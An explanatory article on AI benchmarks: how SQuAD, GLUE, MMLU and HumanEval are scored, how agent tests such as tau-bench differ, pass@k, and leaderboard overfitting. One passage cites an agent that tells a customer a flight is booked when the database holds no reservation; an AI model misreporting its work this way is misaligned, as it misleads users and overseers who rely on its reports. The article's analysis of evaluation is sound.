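# Static AI benchmarks and whether their single-score design suits the evaluation of agents

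## Static benchmarks, agents and what a single score is

An AI benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare systems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have long been tested mainly on static benchmarks. In a static benchmark, the model answers each question in a fixed set once, and a program scores each answer against a stored answer or a stored test. The average of those results is the single score people use to rank models. Developers now also build agents, which use a model to edit files, browse websites or deal with customers. Tests for agents look very different from a list of questions, but most still produce a single score.

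### One static test, taken apart

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is one of the best-known static benchmarks and tests reading. Paid crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. One paragraph explains that precipitation is water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity". A worker asked what causes precipitation to fall and highlighted the word "gravity". That word is stored as the reference answer, and a program compares the model's answer with it.

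Every answer in SQuAD has to be a stretch of text from the paragraph the question is about. This rules out many interesting questions, but Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. Scoring takes little more than comparing words. One measure counts exact matches, and another gives partial credit for overlap. Because careful readers may still highlight slightly different words, at least two more crowdworkers answered each question in the evaluation sets, and a model gets credit for matching any of the stored answers.

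The articles are split at random into three parts. Developers train their models on 80% and check their progress on another 10%. The remaining 10% is the held-out test set, which developers never see, because a model trained on the questions could score well from memory. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports that the test set was still not public four years after the dataset's release. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that also scores models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

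Each question yields a score between 0 and 1, and the benchmark's result is the mean of these scores. On SQuAD's word-overlap measure, people reached 86.8% and the first model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built reached 51.0%. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by this mean.

### What an agent is

An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools and sees the results of its actions. A model on its own only produces text, so a scaffold (some authors write "harness") turns that text into actions. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and a loop to act in. It sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. If the model's reply names a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. The tools give the model access to an environment, such as a folder of code, a database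 or a website.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in three short equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, which begins with the task description. The model's decision rule π uses that history to pick an action aₜ, such as a search for files that mention a certain word. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, such as "found 5 files". The scaffold appends both to the history, and the next step starts from the longer history. If the history becomes too long for the model, the scaffold has to cut some of it. A static question has a much shorter formula, answer = g(x), where x is the question and g is a single pass through the model.

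An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps in one attempt. The end state is what the environment contains once the agent has stopped. What the agent reports in its trajectory may not match the end state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, although success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

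### A reading question and an airline booking

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used agent benchmark built at the company Sierra, also uses airline bookings. In one example, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's written policy does not allow. The agent should refuse and suggest reaching the same goal by cancelling the booking and making a new one. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

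Yao and colleagues print a complete trajectory in which an agent books a flight. The customer wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May, but mentions only when it becomes relevant that she will not leave before 11 a.m. The agent looks up her profile and finds two direct flights, but both leave too early. It then searches for connections, and she picks one that costs $255. She wants to pay with two travel certificates, but the policy allows only one, so the agent applies the $250 certificate and charges the remaining $5 to her card. In total, the agent sends her seven messages and makes four tool calls, and only the last call changes the database.

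| | Reading question | Airline request |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has at the start | The paragraph and the question | An opening request, a policy and a set of tools |
| Steps | One reply | 11 in the printed example, with a limit of 30 |
| The world | Stays as it was | Reservations and payments change |
| Acceptable paths | One phrase, or a few variants of it | Many conversations that lead to the same booking |
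| Side effects | None | A wrong cancellation or charge remains in the records |
| Cost | One call to the model | A call for every step, plus the simulated customer |

The agent could have looked for connections first, or settled the payment before the flight, and the database would have ended up the same. Yao and colleagues allow for this by comparing the final database with the correct one rather than prescribing an order of steps. Freedom over the path also means that an early error can affect later steps, whereas a mistake on one SQuAD question can't make the next one harder. If an agent quotes a wrong price, for example, the customer may cancel something because of it, and every later step then deals with a situation that should never have arisen.

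Evaluations need to check for side effects separately, because an agent can do what the customer wanted and also something nobody wanted. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, tests both whether the agent completed the task and whether it made unintended changes.

For each retail task, Yao and colleagues paid about 38 cents for the agent and another 23 cents for the simulated customer, at 2024 prices. These costs are small for one attempt, but they add up when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks and each should be run several times.

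### Where the line runs

A test is static if its whole input is fixed before the model starts, and interactive if any of the input depends on the model's earlier actions. This distinction doesn't depend on the test's subject, difficulty or scoring method.

*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two benchmarks for web browsing. In the original Mind2Web, a system predicts the next action from a stored web page, and its prediction doesn't affect the pages that follow. WebArena runs working websites, where a wrong click leads to the wrong page. Mind2Web looks like a test of agents, but it is static, and Yehudai and colleagues object that it misses how one error leads to others. GAIA, by contrast, is interactive because its questions call for browsing and tool use, but a program grades the short final answer against a reference answer, much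 as in SQuAD.

Coding questions can be used in either static or interactive tests. In HumanEval, the model is given the specification of a small function and writes the code in one reply. A program then runs the code against tests, but the model doesn't receive the results, so the benchmark is static. If the model were given the error messages and allowed to try again, the same questions would become an interactive test.

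A mathematics question with a calculator is more awkward. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems that a model normally answers in one go. With a calculator the test is interactive by the letter of the definition, since the number that comes back depends on what the model typed in. Hardly anything else changes. The calculator keeps no records that the model could damage, and the final answer faces the same reference answer as before. Kim and colleagues bring up this very case and remark that current models do not need the calculator. They prefer a definition based on need. Let A be the best average success that any interacting system could achieve on a task, and S the best that any system could achieve in a single pass. They call the task agentic if

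(A − S) / A > δ

where δ is a threshold that varies with the task. If the best agent succeeds 60% of the time and the best single reply 45%, interaction accounts for a quarter of the achievable success. For GSM8K with a calculator the figure would be close to zero.

This definition captures the reason to use an agent, but the tasks that meet it change as models improve. Kim and colleagues accept this, and give SWE-bench as an example of a task that may one day need only a single reply. In SWE-bench, a system receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project, along with the project's code, and has to produce a fix that passes the project's tests.

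Some evidence already supported the prediction. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro no tools and put the project's code into the prompt. It solved 38% of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks, while carefully tuned agent scaffolds around the same model solved 32%. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50.8% with the same method.

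"One reply" makes the method sound somewhat simpler than it was. The system wrote eight candidate fixes per task and chose among them using tests and a majority vote; without that validation, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 32%. For most of the tasks, the full code was too long even for a prompt of two million tokens (word fragments), so the model first had to rank the files by relevance, and the least relevant were left out. The strongest agents of the time still did better. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) also found, with other models, that a simple agent loop worked reasonably well and that single replies to very long prompts did less well, even when the prompts contained all the relevant code. It concludes that SWE-bench is best used as a test of agents.

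The result also shows that the formula is hard to apply in practice, because in general nobody knows A or S, only the scores of the systems people have built. With scores of 32% and 38%, the formula gives a value of interaction of about −0.19. The true value can never be negative, because an agent can always answer at once, so those scaffolds were not the best possible use of the model.

There is a firmer reason why SWE-bench tasks might come to need only a single reply while the airline tasks will not. Jiang and colleagues observe that the project's files contain everything needed to fix the bug from the start, so exploring them is a convenience for models that cannot read them all at once. But no file the agent could read records the airline customer's dislike of early flights, so even a better model would have to ask the customer, though perhaps with fewer questions.

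The definition by procedure is therefore more useful for describing a test. SWE-bench is interactive when run with tools and static when run in a single prompt, whichever model takes it, and a reader of the score can find out which procedure was used. It is less clear how much this difference should affect testing practice, and the bodies that write guidance treat it differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, presents one draft set of practices for both language models and agent systems. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excludes agents from its guidance. It says that many of its practices apply to agents, but that reliability, scaffold design and the set-up of the test environment raise further problems.

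Those problems are not visible in the score. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues (2024) tested, scored 35.2% on the airline tasks, and that figure could be listed on a leaderboard just like a SQuAD result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for such a figure to be worth reading. A system should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the check should be positive if and only if the task is complete. Both conditions are easy to accept for a SQuAD question whose answer is "gravity". Ranking systems by one number also requires knowing whether the 35.2% reflects GPT-4o alone or also its scaffold, whether a second run would give the same result, whether a simple booking should count as much as a complicated one, and whether success with a simulated customer carries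 over to real ones.

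## What SQuAD, GLUE, MMLU and HumanEval measured

SQuAD, GLUE, MMLU and HumanEval came out between 2016 and 2021. SQuAD tests reading, GLUE tests sentence understanding, MMLU tests knowledge of school and professional subjects, and HumanEval tests programming. All four produce a score out of 100, but their scoring rules differ so much that a 70 on one is hardly comparable to a 70 on another. The first three also come with a human score, each obtained by a different method.

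### SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University built SQuAD because the reading tests of the time were either high in quality or large, but not both. MCTest had only 2,640 carefully written questions, too few to train the models that researchers wanted to try. The large datasets came from programs that blanked out a word in a news story or a children's book, so the task was only to predict the missing word. SQuAD's crowdworkers had about four minutes to write up to five questions on a paragraph, and the web page disabled copying and pasting to make the workers use their own words.

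SQuAD's two measures are exact match, which is all or nothing, and F1, which gives the partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Denver Broncos" and a model answers "the Denver Broncos team". The program drops "the", which leaves three words. Exact match is 0 because of the extra word "team". Two of the three words occur in the reference, so precision is 2/3, and both reference words occur in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1.

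Partial credit seems fair here, since most readers would accept the answer, but it works less well for dates. One SQuAD answer is "19 October 1512". A model that replied "19 October 1513" would have the year wrong and still get an F1 of 0.67. Exact match rightly gives that reply zero, but it also gives zero to the answer about the football team, which is too strict, so it helps to have both scores.

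Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human score from answers they had already collected. They treated the second crowdworker's answer to each question as the human attempt and scored it against the others. This gave the F1 score of 86.8% mentioned earlier and an exact-match score of 77.0%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", so the points people lost are a poor measure of how well they read. A model trained on tens of thousands of these answers could gain some of those points just by learning where crowdworkers tend to start and stop highlighting.

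The first model, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) with 180 million features, scored 51.0% on F1 and 40.4% on exact match. It chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its errors came from picking the wrong words within that sentence. Within four months, a neural network reached an F1 of 70.3%. In November 2016, *NewsQA* reported that the best published F1 was 77.8% and, using another method, estimated human performance at 80.7%. The best model was about three points behind people by that estimate, but more than thirteen behind by the 91.2% that later became the standard human score for version 1.1 of the dataset.

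*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) acknowledges that some systems had passed people on exact match by mid-2018. That October, a little over two years after the original SQuAD's release, *BERT* (2018) reported results for a new Google language model of the same name. Seven BERT models working together outscored people on both exact match (87.4% to 82.3%) and F1 (93.2% to 91.2%).

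SQuAD 2.0 replaced SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer somewhere in the paragraph. A model could therefore pick the phrase that looked most related to the question without checking that the paragraph supported it. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang asked crowdworkers to write these questions so that each fitted its paragraph and had a tempting wrong answer in it. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the treaty's name, and the Act is the tempting wrong answer. On these questions, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other reply.

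Almost half of the test questions are labeled unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9%. The best model at release reached an F1 of 66.3%, although the same design had scored 85.8% on the old version. People reached 89.5%, but this time the human answer was a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question, which is more generous than using one person's answer. When the researchers checked 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions by hand, 7% had an answer, and a model that found it would be marked wrong.

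BERT reached 83.1% on SQuAD 2.0 within months. In May 2024, the top entry on Stanford's public leaderboard still dated from June 2021. It had scored 90.9% on exact match and 93.2% on F1, above the human scores of 86.8% and 89.5%. The lack of a new leader for nearly three years suggests that developers had stopped competing on SQuAD 2.0.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A model could top the SQuAD leaderboard even if all it could do was pick out phrases from a text. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems that could handle many language tasks, including some with very little training data. They based the main score on nine existing datasets, four of them with privately held test data, and set up a website where developers could upload their systems' predictions for scoring.

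The GLUE team did not measure human performance on the nine tasks, but Nangia and Bowman did a year later in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). The table compares their human scores with those of the best model at that time, a BERT variant called BigBird.

| Task | What the system decides | Test items | Measure | People | Best model, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,000 | Matthews correlation | 66.4 | 65.4 |
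| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 1,800 | Accuracy | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 1,700 | Accuracy / F1 | 80.8 / 86.3 | 88.2 / 91.1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 1,400 | Two correlations | 92.7 / 92.6 | 89.5 / 89.0 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 391,000 | Accuracy / F1 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.6 / 72.7 |
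| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 20,000 | Accuracy on familiar / new kinds of text | 92.0 / 92.8 | 87.9 / 87.4 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question taken from SQuAD | 5,400 | Accuracy | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 3,000 | Accuracy | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows when a noun replaces its pronoun | 146 | Accuracy | 95.9 | 65.1 |
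| GLUE score | | | Unweighted mean | 87.1 | 83.9 |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If 70% of the sentences in a set are grammatical, a program that always replies "grammatical" scores 70%. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1 and gives such a program 0. The human score of 66.4 on CoLA (a correlation of 0.664) therefore doesn't mean that people judged two thirds of the sentences correctly. F1 uses the same formula as in SQuAD, but precision and recall count sentence pairs that the system labels as equivalent instead of words.

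To get the GLUE score, the website first averages the two measures of any task that has two, and then averages the nine results. For people this gives

(66.4 + 97.8 + 83.55 + 92.65 + 69.95 + 92.4 + 91.2 + 93.6 + 95.9) / 9 ≈ 87.1

GLUE's overall score combines correlations with percentages and gives WNLI's 146 items the same weight as QQP's 391,000. But it gave researchers one number to quote, which became the benchmark's main result.

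The best of the first models tested on GLUE scored 70.0 overall. None of them did better on WNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, than a program that always gives the more common answer, which gets 65.1%.

For the human figure, Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Five workers labelled each of the 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer. Nangia and Bowman call the result a conservative estimate. On QQP, for example, the model had trained on 364,000 labelled question pairs, while the workers had 20 examples and instructions that did not quite fit, because Nangia and Bowman could not find a simple rule that matched the dataset's labels. On items where all five workers agreed, the human average rises from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rises only from 80.5 to 83.5. When BERT was limited to at most 500 training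 examples per task, its score fell to 68.5. The 87.1 therefore measures how well people do with little practice, while the models they were compared with had trained extensively on the same tasks.

Models passed the human score on GLUE just over a year after the benchmark's launch. The best score was 83.9 on 24 May 2019. In June, Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's MT-DNN had become the first system to beat the human score, with 87.6. By early July the record was 88.4.

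Much of the rise in the best GLUE score came from one small task, WNLI. Researchers found a way to generate extra training examples for it, and the best accuracy rose from 65.1% to 90.4%. Because WNLI is one of nine tasks, that 25.3-point gain adds 2.8 points to the GLUE score. The best model in May had trailed people by 3.2 points.

GLUE also contains a diagnostic set that does not count towards the score. Its 1,100 examples cover matters such as negation and words like "all" and "some". In one example, the model must recognise that "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird". On a scale where guessing scores about 0, people reached 0.80 on this set and models in mid-2019 reached 0.42. The average GLUE score had passed the human level while models were still poor at a part of language understanding that GLUE was designed to test.

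Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced a replacement, *SuperGLUE*, before models had beaten GLUE. They kept the design but looked for harder tasks. They received about 30 proposals, tested the suitable ones on both BERT and people, and rejected any that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without long training. Eight tasks remained, two of them from GLUE. In one, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose the cause: the sun was rising, or someone had cut the grass. The tasks again have equal weights, because the team lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently. People scored 89.8 and the best baseline model 71.5.

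Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close, but models closed them in less than two years. Microsoft announced a score of 89.9 for its DeBERTa model and 90.3 for a combination of several such models. The AI Index (2021), a yearly report on the field, listed DeBERTa at the top of the leaderboard and pointed out that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. *DeBERTa* (2020), the developers' own paper, calls the result a milestone but says the model had not reached human-level understanding of language.

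The human figure was also too rough to support such a close comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) judged the SuperGLUE human baselines unreliable. For some tasks, the baseline came from a majority vote among five workers on 100 random test items. If people get about 90% of 100 items right, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 3 points. If all eight tasks had samples of that size, the standard error of their average would be about 1 point, which is larger than DeBERTa's lead of 0.1 points for the single model and 0.5 for the combination.

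GLUE has little left to measure. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.8 on it, and Microsoft later reported that another of its models, T-NLRv5, had matched human performance on MNLI and RTE, which the company said were the last two GLUE tasks where people had been ahead.

### MMLU

By 2020 language models had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a large part of the web, but the popular benchmarks tested very little of what those texts contain. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to test this knowledge. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each.

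MMLU differs from SQuAD and GLUE in that a model must rely on what it learned before the test. Developers who wanted a good SQuAD score first trained their model on SQuAD's own training questions. MMLU provides only five example questions per subject and a small set for adjusting settings. This makes a high score harder to get, and it lets one model take the whole test without separate training for each of the 57 subjects.

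An MMLU prompt begins with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about a certain subject follow. Next come up to five solved examples, then the new question with its four options, and finally "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the evaluation program takes the most probable of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the model's choice. If the model gives A 10%, B 30%, C 25% and D 5%, the choice is B, even though the remaining 30% is on tokens that aren't options. The original procedure doesn't let the model write anything before it answers, including the steps of a calculation.

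Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for MMLU because free-form answers are notoriously hard to evaluate. But random guessing among four options scores about 25%, so the useful part of the scale runs from 25 to 100. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. If we assume that it guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, it could answer (43.9 − 25) / 75, or about a quarter, of the questions. That assumption is crude, since a model can often rule out one or two options, but the calculation shows how much of a low score may be luck.

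The three smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored highest, at 48.9%, although it was less than a tenth the size of the largest GPT-3.

The MMLU score is the share of all test questions that a model gets right, so subjects with more questions count for more. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, with results ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects were in science or mathematics and depended on calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could complete a list of the order of operations in arithmetic and then give 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. They suggest that the model picked up facts more readily than procedures.

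MMLU has two human baselines. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 exceeded from the start. The other baseline, 89.8%, is an estimate for experts that combines 95th-percentile scores on the real exams (about 87% for the medical questions) with "an educated guess" where no such data existed. No person or group has scored 89.8% on the whole test, and no single person could be expected to, since that would require expertise in medicine, law and physics.

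Leading models scored around 90% on MMLU by about 2024, so it now does little to separate the best systems. Wrong answers in its key also make the last few points hard to interpret.

### HumanEval

SQuAD, GLUE and MMLU score a model against answers written in advance. This doesn't work for computer programs, because a programming task has countless correct solutions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, to score Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many existing exercises, which Codex might have memorized.

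Each problem gives the name and inputs of a Python function and describes what it should do. Codex writes the function. One description asks for the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list, and gives examples such as [5, 8, 7, 1], for which the answer is 12. The evaluation program runs the function on hidden inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The function has to pass all of these tests, which average 7.7 per problem.

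Earlier work mostly compared the model's code with a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure of text overlap from machine translation. Chen and colleagues show why that fails. One of their problems asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime. A correct solution by Codex returns "false" for the number 1 and then tries every possible divisor. A wrong solution tries the same divisors but omits the check for 1, so it counts 1 as prime. Another correct solution handles even numbers separately and stops at the square root. A text comparison would tend to rate the first correct program as more similar to the wrong one than to the other correct one. When Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores for right and wrong programs on four randomly chosen problems, the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily.

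The tests replace the reference text and check what a program does with the test inputs, regardless of how the code looks. Programmers judge each other's code in much the same way. HumanEval is static, but its grader has to run the model's code and check what happens, which was a step towards the grading of agents. The database check in τ-bench follows the same idea. Running a model's code may damage the machine, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. A handful of tests can also miss a mistake, which a comparison with the one right word in SQuAD could not do in the same way.

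Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt at each. GPT-J, an open model half its size, solved 11.4%, and GPT-3 solved none. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct stand-alone functions, reached 37.7%. HumanEval has no human baseline, so the only reference point is a perfect score. Leading models scored above 90% by about 2024, which leaves little room to rank them.

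### Several attempts at one problem: pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at a problem may succeed where the first failed. Chen and colleagues therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. They estimate it from a larger number of attempts, n, at each problem, and set n to 200. If they made only k attempts at each problem and counted the problems with at least one success, the result would depend heavily on luck.

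Suppose that c of the n attempts pass. Now imagine picking k of the n at random, without picking any of them twice. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k that n things can form. The n − c failed attempts can form C(n − c, k) groups, and these are the only groups without a success. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

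If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the value is 1. The benchmark's score is the average of this value over all problems.

If 3 of 10 attempts pass and k is 5, the 7 failures can form C(7, 5) = 21 groups of five, out of C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

Estimating pass@5 from the success rate alone gives a lower figure than picking five different attempts would. It amounts to picking with replacement, so the same failed attempt can use up several of the five picks. With three passes out of 10, the estimated success rate is 0.3, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.168 = 0.832.

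A single example can't show which number is closer to the truth, but the formula is right on average. If p is the model's true chance of passing, k separate attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The ratio C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of groups of k attempts that failed completely, so its average over many repetitions is also (1 − p)ᵏ, whatever the value of n. The shortcut replaces p with the estimate c/n. Because the curve (1 − p)ᵏ bends upwards for k above 1, underestimates of p raise the calculated failure rate more than equally large overestimates lower it, so the shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. A developer using the shortcut could therefore raise a model's score just by making more attempts, which would make comparisons between models unreliable.

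Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. The rise would have been larger if all the problems had been equally hard, because a model with a 28.8% chance on every problem would almost certainly solve each of them within 100 attempts. Codex instead had a chance of 0.9 on one of the published examples and 0.005 on another, and it failed to solve nearly a third of the problems in 100 attempts. For one smaller Codex model, a low temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, gave the best result with one attempt. With 100 attempts a high temperature was best, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works.

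A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Given 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S wrote at least one correct function for 77.5% of the problems, but identifying the correct one required the hidden tests. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems.

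## Why reference answers made progress easy to track

SQuAD, GLUE and their successors took their format from research on speech recognition and machine translation. US government funders adopted the format in the 1980s, after a decade of paying for almost no work in either field. It lets researchers compare their systems without trusting one another, and the rankings it produced have held up better than statistical theory gave reason to expect.

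### The common task method

John Pierce, an engineer and executive at Bell Labs, helped bring about the halt in US funding for machine translation and speech recognition, which lasted from 1975 to 1986 by the linguist Mark Liberman's account. Pierce led a critical review of machine translation in 1966, and three years later he compared most people in speech recognition to mad inventors, whose projects produced no sure knowledge.

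It came back through Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Wayne's programmes defined the task in advance and gave every team the same data, and NIST scored the results as a neutral party. Some researchers felt they were back in first grade, but people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Many groups joined without any funding.

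Liberman calls this the common task method. Competitors all get the same training data, including the right answers, and try to learn a rule that predicts those answers. An automatic referee then reports each rule's score on test data that no competitor has seen. SQuAD follows this pattern closely.

In Liberman's experience, error rates in such contests fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. An error rate of 40% that falls by a fifth each year reaches about 13% after five years. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and a gain of 1% may be a reason to celebrate. A field can advance in such small steps only if its test can detect them.

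In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho expects researchers who share data, code and a common challenge to revise and test their methods in rapid cycles. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films customers would like, had the data and the challenge, but competitors couldn't build on one another's code. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now largely depends on beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning.

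### What made two scores comparable

All systems answer the same questions, which makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 780. If each had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be about 1.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Now suppose they answered the same questions and differed on only 60, with A right on 40 and B right on 20. The other 940 questions don't affect the difference, and the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) saw this kind of overlap in a real contest, where the best entries failed on roughly the same items.

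Stored answers keep opinion out of the scoring. People judge what the right answers are before any model takes the test, and every model is scored against the same answers, including any that are wrong. Because scoring takes very little time or money, a researcher can try a small change and know the result the same day.

Repeating a test is also easy if the model still exists. Developers who submit models to SQuAD's leaderboard have to upload the model itself to a platform called CodaLab. Miller and colleagues could therefore rerun more than 100 leaderboard models for their 2020 paper, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, with the original settings and on questions that didn't exist when the models were built.

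The human score gives models a target, but it depends on who takes the test. Miller and colleagues practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 more. They did significantly better than Rajpurkar's crowdworkers and about as well as the best models of the time, which had supposedly surpassed humans.

### Why reuse ought to spoil a test

A hidden test set protects against memorised answers, but not against repeated use. Each published score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score may end up with a model that suits only those questions, a problem statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

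Blum and Hardt show that a competitor can raise a leaderboard score without ever looking at the data. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and the competitor submits 500 lists of random answers. All of them score close to 50%, but about half land slightly above it, by 0.6 points on average. The competitor keeps those lists and, for each question, submits the answer that most of them give. The small advantages add up, so the new list scores about 58%, though it would still score 50% on fresh questions.

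The sheer number of attempts is not what does the damage. If k models are chosen before anyone sees a score, and each answers n questions, a standard bound gives

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

On a test of 10,000 questions, one model's score is within 1.4 points of its true value with 95% confidence. If a million models take the test, all their scores are within 3.0 points with the same confidence. But these bounds assume that the models don't depend on the test questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that feedback from earlier scores breaks this assumption, because the hidden questions then influence the model.

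When a leaderboard reports every score, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions can double it. Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The competitor would then learn nothing from most of the 500 random lists.

The proof relies on a limit to how much a competitor can learn from the feedback. If the margin is one percentage point, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models someone submits. This limits the number of possible feedback histories that anyone could adapt to, so the bound above can cover all of them at once. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely grows with the number of submissions.

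Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, and there was little overfitting for it to prevent. They suggest this is because developers who only check whether their latest model scores well above their previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

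### What happened on new questions

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for overfitting on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. Researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, often tuning their models on the same images that produced the published scores. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals, and showed each one to at least ten crowdworkers, who marked whether it belonged to a given class. They then tested models from a decade of research on the resulting 10,000 images.

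The models lost between 11 and 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 model that helped to start the rise of deep learning, came 64th on both lists. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

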